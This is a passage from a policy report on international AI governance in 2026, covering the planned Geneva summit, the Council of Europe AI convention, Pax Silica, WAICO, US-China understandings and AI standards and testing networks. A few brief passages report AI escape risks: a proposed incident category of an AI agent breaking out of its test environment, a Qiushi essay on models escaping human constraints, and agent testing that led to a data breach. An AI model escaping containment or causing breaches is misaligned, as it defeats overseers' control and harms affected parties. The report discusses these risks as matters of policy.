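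Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported that members from every group in the Swiss parliament wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit. Gerhard Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament, calls in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* for an international basis for handling extreme risks and for independent testing of models that their makers now largely test themselves. He says the Federal Council supports a cross-party motion with these aims.

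However, the government will not pursue a treaty. A separate motion by the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura asked it to use the summit to start a process towards a binding agreement on severe risks from highly capable AI. The Federal Council opposed the motion in November but shared some of her concerns, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). This fits the view of Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, who said in July that international governance of AI was welcome if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Not pursuing a treaty also makes it easier for the United States to attend.

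### What a neutral host can and cannot supply

A neutral host can offer rivals a place to meet without either appearing to give in. The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and they returned a year later for trade talks. A host can also keep early discussions confidential, so that delegations can try out a compromise before their parliaments or press attack it. A chair whom both sides trust can write a draft that neither would accept from the other.

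The summit will offer little confidentiality, because the organisers planned catering for about 2,200 people and want to stream parts of it. Governments would have to make any real compromises in the working groups beforehand.

Neutrality can also make a mediator less credible. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that a mediator who only wants peace has an incentive to say whatever will produce a deal, so neither side should fully believe what the mediator says about the other. A mediator who leans towards one side can be more convincing when telling that side to compromise. Switzerland wants a successful summit, so China might reasonably doubt a Swiss assurance that the United States was ready to make concessions. Switzerland would be more persuasive if it could show China evidence, such as an American draft.

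Hosting also does not give Switzerland power over the leading AI states. Switzerland cannot withhold chips, open a large market or offer military protection. The Swiss president of the November 2026 weapons conference controlled its timetable but could not get the treaty mandate that Switzerland wanted. Better chairing will not make the United States or China accept a rule it does not want.

### Is Switzerland neutral enough?

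Russia disputes Switzerland's neutrality. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That August, Russia rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. Gianotti may not reassure Moscow either, since CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024, while she led it.

The Swiss government replies that neutrality forbids military support for a country at war but permits sanctions. It refused, for example, to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine. Russia has still negotiated in Geneva despite its objection, even under a Swiss president. The objection matters less for an AI summit than for a peace conference, because Russia is not a leading AI power. It would matter more if China adopted it.

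Switzerland has also taken sides on what AI governance should contain. On 6 July 2026, Rösti told the UN Dialogue that AI must be "firmly anchored" in human rights and warned against arbitrary surveillance. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he was speaking for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chairs this year. China does not belong to the coalition, and the United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving. The Swiss view that a country can stay out of wars while speaking out on human rights is consistent, but a Chinese delegate may still not see Rösti as an impartial chair on surveillance. Switzerland could reduce this problem by sharing the chair of a working group on surveillance, as the UN does with its Dialogue.

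Switzerland's economic interests raise a different doubt. According to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), Rösti said in September that the summit's main aim was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. The internal papers also include a concern about Geneva's future, because UN headquarters wants to move parts of digital policy to New York and Gulf states are trying to attract international organisations. Switzerland therefore has a stake in where AI governance happens as well as in what it achieves.

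The draft sponsorship offer promised a seat on a panel in the official programme and two places at a VIP dinner to any company paying at least 250,000 francs. The Federal Council has since said that sponsors will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. It could make this easier to believe by publishing the sponsors' names and contributions before the working groups finish their drafts.

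None of this disqualifies Switzerland, because every possible host has interests. Some respondents to the spring consultation thought Switzerland's reliable institutions were a better argument for it as host than its neutrality. Switzerland also has no leading AI developer of its own, so it has less to gain from a rule that favours one company or country over another.

### Singapore as an alternative

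Singapore has become a convener on AI without claiming Swiss-style neutrality. It cooperates closely with the American armed forces, trades heavily with China and, like Switzerland, imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022. Its diplomat Burhan Gafoor still chaired the UN's second cyber working group, which included Russia and the United States and adopted a consensus report in 2025.

In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 AI researchers and other experts from 11 countries, including people from leading American companies and Tsinghua University in Beijing. They published the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. It did not bind any government, but it showed that American and Chinese specialists could agree on which technical problems to work on.

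Singapore's advantage is technical, because its government develops its own tools for testing AI and can offer a working method. Geneva has the ICRC, the UN agencies and far more diplomatic missions than Singapore, and civil society groups can speak more freely there. The two could divide the work, with researchers preparing a text in Singapore and diplomats negotiating it in Geneva. Participants in the Swiss roundtable named Singapore among the countries Switzerland should work with.

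### Applying the Montreux method to AI incidents

Switzerland could try this approach with the norm that governments should make AI developers report serious incidents and should warn other countries that may be affected. Costa Rica asked for compatible incident reports at the UN Dialogue, and Latvia wanted a way to warn others about attacks on training data.

The small group would be fairly easy to design because the roles in the Montreux Document have close equivalents in AI. One state is home to the developer, another buys or uses the system, and a third suffers the harm. A group of 15 to 20 governments could include the United States, China, Britain and France, which are home to developers, and India, Brazil and Kenya, whose people depend heavily on foreign systems. Companies and national cyber response teams would also need to take part.

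Getting the two critical states, the United States and China, to come would be harder. In 2006 the United States depended on contractors and had an interest in making their use legitimate. It would want AI incident reports for early warning of attacks, which an American official said in June 2026 it might discuss with partner countries. China is unlikely to be one of those partners, and each government would fear that a report might reveal what its companies can do.

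Restating existing law would work less well for AI. The Montreux drafters could draw on the Geneva Conventions, which every state has accepted, but no comparable treaty requires a government to tell another that an AI system has failed. There are national and regional rules to build on, though they do not bind other states. California's 2025 law gives the largest developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, the EU requires reports from the makers of the most powerful models, and China makes network operators report serious cyber incidents within hours.

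A Geneva text could therefore state that existing duties still apply when AI is involved and present its other provisions as good practice. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, written by an organisation that hopes to contribute to the summit, also recommends applying existing rules to AI before writing new ones. This approach would suit Rösti's preference for minimal governance, and perhaps Washington's, but the text would have a weaker legal core than the Montreux Document.

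Experts would then have to define a serious incident. They might start with three events: the theft of an advanced model's weights, an AI agent breaking into systems outside its test environment, and an attack on critical infrastructure carried out mostly by AI. They would also have to keep reports from helping attackers. One solution is a short confidential warning within 72 hours, followed by a fuller account once the developer has fixed the problem. Governments could send the warnings through the UN's existing directory of cyber contacts.

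No organisation has the authority in AI that the ICRC has in humanitarian law. The UN's scientific panel could describe incidents, but its mandate prevents it from recommending rules. Switzerland might ask several national AI safety institutes to write the draft together, provided at least one American and one Chinese institution took part.

Joining later would be simple, perhaps too simple, because sixty governments could send letters of support even if no leading AI developer were based in any of their countries. The security companies' code is a more useful precedent because customers enforced it. Governments could agree to buy AI only from companies that report incidents to an independent body. This would have some effect even if a developer's home state passed no law, though less than on security companies, since large AI developers depend less on government contracts.

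The Montreux Document took 32 months, and Switzerland had only 16 between securing the summit in February 2026 and holding it. With about six months left, Switzerland could realistically use the summit to announce the group, publish a first draft and set a deadline for finishing it. The United Arab Emirates and Japan have expressed interest in hosting later summits, so one of them could take over the unfinished text.

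### The four tests

The Montreux Document passes the procedural test because the 17 original states adopted it by consensus and the others chose to join. The organisers made consensus easier by starting with a group that had an interest in the subject. The Geneva summit has no text to test yet, and if it produces only partnerships, the test will not apply.

The Montreux Document has the support of 61 states, just below the minimum of about 65. The United States, Britain, Iraq and Afghanistan all supported it from the start, which matters more than the four missing states. The Geneva summit will probably be compared with the one in New Delhi, where 90 countries signed. An AI security draft that only 15 countries supported would be worth more if the United States and China were among them.

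The Montreux Document is more precise than most texts on AI. An outsider can check whether a state licenses security companies or requires them to train their staff, although the document only recommends these measures. The theme and priorities of the Geneva summit are far too general to be checked in this way.

As of December 2026, the Montreux Document has had a partial effect. Switzerland based a law on it, and companies accept outside monitoring under the code that followed, but the document has not restrained states that stayed outside it, above all Russia. The Geneva summit is scheduled for 2027, so it has had no effect yet.

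## Agreements among smaller groups of states

The Montreux Document began with 17 states, and others could join later. Three recent agreements on AI also began with a limited group. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. China has promoted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). None of the three includes both the United States and China, the two critical states.

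| Agreement | Signatories | US | China | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 20 countries and the EU | Signed, not ratified | No | Treaty, not yet in force |
| Pax Silica declaration, 2025 | 24 after June 2026, including the EU | Yes | No | Non-binding |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | 29 countries | No | Yes | Treaty founding an organisation |

### A treaty negotiated under a Swiss chair

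The governments of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, began to consider an AI treaty in 2019. A 2020 study suggested a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and lets each state decide how to apply them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the study's reasons: detailed rules might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would join a framework convention more readily.

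The Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider chaired the negotiations from April 2022. The 46 members worked with the EU and 11 outside states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, which could speak but not vote. Representatives of 68 campaign groups and companies observed the plenary sessions, but delegates settled the contentious points in confidential meetings. They agreed on a text in March 2024, and governments began signing it that September.

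States that join the treaty must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. Its principles include human dignity, transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability. The treaty is binding, but governments have wide discretion over how to comply. They must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures. According to the official commentary by the Council of Europe (2024), existing laws may be enough, as may guidance with no legal force, so a government with sound human rights laws might have to change very little.

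Earlier drafts set stronger requirements. The first, from June 2022, covered both public and private actors and gave people specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision or to know that they were dealing with an AI system. The final text does not include these rights. For example, it requires states only to "seek to ensure" that people are told they are dealing with an AI system, as appropriate for the context.

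### Looser duties for companies

States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, they need only "address risks and impacts". Each state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. If banks use AI to refuse loans, for example, a government could respond with just a voluntary code of conduct. Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the principles, in the EU's case through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

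The United States, Canada and Britain opposed binding duties for companies, according to Swissinfo's *US stooge or neutral Swiss?* (2024). Some campaigners accused Schneider of giving up those duties to get an American signature. One of them, the lawyer Francesca Fanucci, said that "proverbial Swiss neutrality" was sometimes lost in the sessions. Schneider replied that the 46 members had decided the content and agreed unanimously that the treaty should reach beyond Europe. The committee's secretary argued that protecting Europeans required standards that the main producers of AI would also follow.

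The published drafts show that the duties were removed, but the states' positions remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change was due to the United States. Britain, a member of the Council, might have pressed for it anyway. If the duties were dropped in return for American participation, the trade has gone badly so far. The United States signed in September 2024 under President Biden but has not ratified, and it now rejects global governance of AI.

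### The national security exemption

No state has to apply the Council of Europe's AI convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. A company that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service is as exempt as the service itself. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". The official commentary says that the convention covers ordinary police work and that national security activities must still comply with international law, including human rights treaties. That requirement is a real limit, but it comes from older treaties and the convention adds nothing to it.

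The treaty does not cover national defence, because the Council's statute excludes it. The treaty also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore does little to address many of the dangers that security officials worry about most, such as military AI or a powerful model that a developer is still testing internally.

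### One ratification out of five

The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, when Albania signed. On 23 October, the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed the same 21 and only one ratification, by the EU in May. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council. The EU does not count towards the three because it is not a state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately. Unless some of them do, the three will have to come from the 15 other Council members that have signed.

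The treaty takes effect at the start of the month after a three-month wait, which begins once enough signatories have ratified it. Even if four more had ratified on 24 October, it could not have been in force before February 2027. Switzerland, whose diplomat steered the treaty through negotiations, announced in February 2025 that it would ratify, but it planned to consult on the necessary changes to its laws only by the end of 2026. It will almost certainly not have ratified the treaty when it hosts the AI summit in June 2027.

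### Pax Silica

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded Pax Silica in December 2025. Its non-binding declaration covers the inputs to AI, above all chips, minerals and energy. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes one aim as reducing global dependence on China, which refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and restricted exports of them in 2025.

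At a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, the group grew to 24 signatories. The ten newcomers were the EU and three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and Kazakhstan. By August there were 25, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

The United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement on AI policy. They favoured "pro-innovation" regulation and agreed to explore jointly exporting complete packages of AI technology, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). This statement, which is mostly against strict rules, is the closest Pax Silica has come to a position on how governments should treat AI.

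The benefits to members are less clear. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants at a forum of experts in July questioned what the initiative had to offer without a public framework or roadmap, and considered the funding small for such an ambition. That month the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The plan includes a system for certifying where shipments of chips and minerals come from, which Panama's ports and customs would try first. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed fund of $250 million. That would be about 0.05% of private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025, based on the figure Guterres gave in Geneva.

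In November, ten of the members also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which opposes the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The ten do not include the EU or the Netherlands, where the company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government already restricts exports of those machines to China independently of the declaration.

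### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were among the best in the United States. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). While they were unavailable, 34 governments at the Pax Silica summit signed a statement with the United States about exporting AI.

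Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, told the summit that Washington was managing the release of advanced models carefully so that "friends and partners" would not be attacked or compromised. He did not respond to questions about Anthropic, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). His concern is serious, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could do an ally great harm in the wrong hands. But allies had no say in the decision, and they learned from it that Washington could cut off a model at any time.

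Tanner and colleagues wrote that many Pax Silica signatories have since sought reassurance that they will keep access to leading American models. They also noted that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable, or were using both. Governments can download many leading Chinese models and keep running them whatever Beijing later decides, although they might not get the next versions.

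None of this has caused members to leave in visible numbers. Pax Silica gained a member between June and August, and ten members were willing to sign a second declaration in November. The order seems to have made allies look for a second supplier, which is a weaker reaction than leaving but could last longer.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at Shanghai's annual AI conference on 26 July 2025. He warned an audience with many delegates from developing countries of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Xi Jinping promoted the idea again that autumn at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. The United States skipped the leaders' meeting at that summit.

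On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, nine days after the UN Dialogue ended in Geneva, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

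No Western government signed on to WAICO. The experts at the July forum also said there were few African participants, but The Next Web counts ten, more than a third of the founders. Even so, support among developing countries is limited. Even if every signatory except Russia, Belarus and Serbia belongs to the Group of 77, fewer than a fifth of that bloc's 134 members have signed.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China has offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. Joining WAICO is different from agreeing to limits on how members build or use AI. Some of the experts called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and thought China had so far helped other countries more by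 releasing open models than through diplomacy.

### What each side wants

The United States, which has most of the world's leading AI computing power, wants reliable hardware suppliers and foreign customers for its AI. According to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), Helberg promotes "innovation sovereignty" in place of the "digital sovereignty" he associates with the UN's Global Digital Compact, which he thinks would lead countries to duplicate one another's investments. His concern about waste is reasonable, since few countries could afford to train a leading model of their own. His advice also suits the commercial interests of the United States, which has the most to sell.

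China has far less computing power than the United States, and American export controls block its access to the best chips. It therefore has reason to present itself as the champion of other countries that feel shut out. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) contrasts WAICO with those controls, which Beijing describes as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An organisation based in Shanghai would also give China more influence over standards and over which models developing countries learn to use.

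At least for now, some governments do not have to choose between these groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Costa Rica joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its minister proposed a plan for compatible rules at the UN Dialogue.

### The United States and China talk directly

The United States and China have agreed to more with each other than in most of these groups. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Yet neither country supported the UN's 2025 resolution on the subject. They apparently preferred a single sentence agreed in private to a longer text that other countries had helped write.

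Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it.

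The Chinese account of the meeting between Xi and Trump is more cautious than the US one. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, which is a proposal and not yet an agreement. The following day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

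Bessent spoke hours before the weapons conference in Geneva adopted its weakened mandate. What he described is no more precise than the call for human judgement that both countries had already accepted there in September. But it comes from the two leaders themselves, so their armed forces may take it more seriously.

The talks have not reduced the competition. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips just before the meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new controls would test the truce between the two countries.

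Scientists have been more specific. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading Chinese and Western researchers proposed red lines for AI. Two of them were that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and that none should substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction. An outsider could recognise a breach of either more easily than a breach of anything Trump and Xi have announced. But the researchers spoke only for themselves, and no government has adopted their list.

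Chinese officials may be moving in the same direction. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Experts at the July forum had disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers were starting to take catastrophic risks seriously. The essay is not official policy, but it is some evidence that they are.

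### Rules for others to adopt, or rival blocs?

Chatham House favours small coalitions. It suggests that governments, researchers and companies agree on common standards for specific problems, such as detecting deepfakes or labelling AI-generated content, which other countries could then adopt. A few willing states can also finish a text that would take all 193 UN member states years to negotiate.

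The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime is an earlier example of an agreement that began among a smaller group of states. The Council negotiated it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. The convention has been widely copied and now has about 80 parties on several continents. But Russia never accepted it and pressed instead for a rival, which became the UN cybercrime treaty of 2024.

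Several experts at the July forum feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together harden the division of AI governance into an American and a Chinese camp. Kazakhstan has joined both, which suggests that this has not happened yet. It could happen quickly if either side demanded exclusive loyalty, for example if the United States supplied its best chips only to countries that stayed out of WAICO.

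Pax Silica and WAICO have produced little for others to adopt, which is the more immediate problem with the hopeful view. The San Francisco Declaration comes closest, since most governments want to protect their technology from theft. But its sponsors mainly have China in mind, and China, one of the two critical states, will be hard to persuade to accept a norm that began as a defence against it. The Council of Europe's convention contains rules that others could copy, but it first needs four more ratifications.

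### The four tests

The convention passes the procedural test because all 46 members of the Council of Europe agreed on the text. The test is of little use for Pax Silica and WAICO, since governments that disliked either one did not have to sign it.

The convention, Pax Silica and WAICO all fall short of the minimum support of about 65 states. If all 27 EU countries are counted as supporters, the convention has 47 and Pax Silica at most 51. WAICO has 29. The United States is the only critical state that has signed the convention, and it is unlikely to ratify it soon. The United States designed Pax Silica and China designed WAICO, each without the other. The understandings between Trump and Xi have the support of both critical states but of no other governments.

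The convention is binding but mostly imprecise, because each state decides which measures are appropriate. A state's duty to declare how it will deal with private companies is easy to check. Only the EU, Norway and Ukraine have made the declaration, although the others can wait until they ratify. The Pax Silica statement on AI policy and the announcements from Shenzhen are too general for an outsider to recognise a breach.

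As of December 2026, none of these agreements has clearly changed how states or companies build or use AI. The EU is carrying out the convention through the AI Act, which it adopted before the convention opened for signature. Pax Silica's customs project in Panama is only a pilot, and WAICO is less than five months old. The US-Chinese safety channel won't be seriously tested until an AI system causes an incident that one government has to explain to the other.

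## Technical standards and shared testing methods

The United States and China have stayed out of each other's coalitions, but both belong to the committee that writes the main international standards for AI. Two Geneva standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, run the committee jointly. Governments do not sign its standards, and companies do not have to follow them, but many do because their customers ask them to.

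### How a standard spreads without a treaty

A hospital that wants to buy software for reading X-rays may have nobody who can judge how carefully the developer works. It can ask bidders for a certificate showing that they follow a published standard. Developers that want the contract get certified, and may ask the same of the firms that supply their models. If enough hospitals do this, a developer without a certificate starts to look careless, and following the standard becomes a norm without diplomats having to negotiate it.

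Regulators can speed up the adoption of technical standards. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a company following the official European standards for the Act meets the requirements those standards cover. World Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate, so a standard approved in Geneva can end up in the law of a country that had no part in writing it.

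According to the United Nations transcript, an official from the EU's data protection supervisor told the UN Dialogue that AI should work like civil aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. Aviation's rules are based on a 1944 treaty that requires a government to tell the others when it departs from a common standard. AI standards have no such treaty, so they depend on buyers and regulators asking for them.

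### Who writes the standards

About 40 countries take an active part in the AI committee through their national standards bodies. Work on a new standard starts if two-thirds of the active members that vote are in favour and at least five promise to send experts. The experts, many of whom work for companies, write the drafts. The national bodies comment on these and then vote. The process usually takes about three years.

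The ITU is a UN agency, so its full members are governments. Companies and universities can pay to join and help draft its standards. A purely technical standard can pass after a four-week comment period if nobody raises a serious objection. If a standard has implications for policy or regulation, the ITU first consults all its member states, and one state can block it at the final meeting.

### ISO/IEC 42001: managing AI

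ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. It must also assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people and society, decide what to do about them, audit its own work and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data comes from and giving outsiders a way to report harm. An organisation can leave out a control if it explains why.

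Outside auditors, paid by the organisation they audit, can certify that it meets the standard. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. It shows that the organisation has a working process, not that its products are safe. A bank could keep its certificate while using a chatbot that misleads one customer in twenty, provided it had recorded the risk and its managers had accepted it.

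Large companies adopted the standard quickly. Amazon obtained a certificate for four of its AI services in November 2024, Anthropic followed in January 2025, and Google and Microsoft have certificates too. China published the same text as a voluntary national standard in 2024. American and Chinese companies can therefore work from a common document, although their governments have never negotiated one on how companies should manage AI.

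The EU did not think ISO/IEC 42001 was enough for its AI Act, which is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights from particular products. It asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write separate standards. Tanner and colleagues report that some experts at their July forum counted the approval of the first of these among the summer's "wins".

### From security guidelines to a European standard

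In November 2023, cybersecurity agencies from 18 countries backed the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. British and American agencies led the work, and companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed. Other supporters included Chile, Nigeria, Japan and Singapore, but not China. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. They advise developers to work out how an attacker might exploit a system, check their suppliers, protect the model's weights, prepare for incidents and test a model's security before releasing it.

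Britain turned much of this advice into a code of practice in January 2025 and took it to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI published a first version that April and a full European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard's 13 principles cover stages from design to the disposal of old models and data.

Many of the standard's requirements use "shall", the word that some delegations could not accept in the Geneva weapons talks. Developers must test the security of every model they release, and treat a major update as a new model and test it again. They must also publish digital fingerprints that let customers check whether anyone has altered the model, and a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Operators must keep logs that investigators can use after an incident.

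General advice backed by agencies from 18 countries became a standard with checkable requirements in a little over two years. National standards bodies in Europe have to adopt it as their own, but companies don't have to follow it, and it is not one of the standards the EU commissioned for the AI Act. There is little evidence that companies have adopted the guidelines or the standard, and neither has a public register of companies that comply.

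### Two meanings of "transparency"

A company that operates in many countries would like to show once that it meets several sets of rules. Syed Ahmed of Infosys told the UN Dialogue that his company had tried to build an AI model to match one country's rules to another's, and had expected this to be easy. The model could match the headings, but the duties under them differed. For example, he said "transparency" meant explainable models in ISO's text and system logs in the AI Act.

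ISO's AI vocabulary defines transparency broadly, as giving the relevant people appropriate information about a system, and treats explainability as a separate property. The AI Act covers logs in one article, information for businesses that use a system in the next, and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI in a much later one.

Comparing only headings can hide practical differences. For example, one developer of loan-decision software might explain every refusal but delete its records each night, while another keeps every record but can't explain any decision. Both might be classed as transparent. But a rejected applicant would get a useful answer only from the first, and a regulator investigating a year later would find records only at the second. Ahmed therefore wanted experts to go "2, 3 steps down" and match individual controls, which is slower but would show a company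 what it still has to do.

### Japan's comparison with ASEAN

Japan has compared the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct with the AI framework of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The 2023 code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes how these organisations can answer questions on subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting to show that they follow the code. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers.

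Uptake of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework was slow at first. Twenty organisations had reported by June 2025 and 25 by May 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. A simpler second version, with multiple-choice questions, came out that month. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that have pledged to use the framework. They include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, many small firms and a school, but no leading Chinese developer. Although the reports are the companies' own accounts of what they do, Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) found that companies in the first round benefited from documenting their practices, internally and in their dealings with outsiders.

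In the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026), adopted in Hanoi in January, ministers agreed to map the Hiroshima code to ASEAN's guide on generative AI. Six months later Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the UN Dialogue that the comparison had found some gaps but many more points in common. He attributed many of the gaps to social and cultural differences.

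This is encouraging, but Iida gave no figures or examples, and Japan does not seem to have published the comparison. Both texts are voluntary and fairly general, so some overlap is unsurprising. Some gaps may also have nothing to do with culture. The Hiroshima code is for organisations that develop AI, whereas much of the ASEAN guide offers policy suggestions for governments, according to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

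Under a March 2026 plan from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* (2026), Japan and Singapore will study how the reporting framework fits with national rules. The two countries would help companies most by publishing a table that shows which ASEAN recommendations a good answer to each Hiroshima question would satisfy.

### The network of government testing institutes

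Rules can refer to the same test only if testers agree on how to run it. In November 2024, government institutes that test advanced AI formed a network to work on this. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

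The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics may also have played a part, since the United States had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute that June.

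The members have run three joint tests, starting in November 2024. In the second, in February 2025, they used a common method to test models in ten languages and compared the results. The third tested AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and how well they handled cybersecurity tasks. Its main purpose was to improve the tests, not to rank the models. UK AISI lists nine members as participants in the third test, all except the United States.

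Small differences in testing method can greatly change a result. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of completing a hacking task in one attempt, and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. An institute that allows one attempt could call the model unreliable, while an institute that allows ten could call it dangerous, even though both measured correctly.

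By early 2026 the network had agreed on eight points, including that testers should say in advance what they want to find out, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first detailed guidance in July. The guidance for outside testers covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings comparable and get the best performance out of a model.

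The members have not settled how much testers should publish. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold material such as data on chemical and biological hazards or details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. How to test a whole system, including its tools and data, is also unsettled. The network plans to focus on agents next, and testing them can itself cause harm. Experts at the July forum discussed a recent case in which OpenAI's tests of unreleased models led to a breach of internal data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

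### A separate Chinese initiative

China is not in the network. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, launched its own initiative at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. The International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems calls on organisations worldwide to pool their testing skills and benchmarks, according to Tanner and colleagues.

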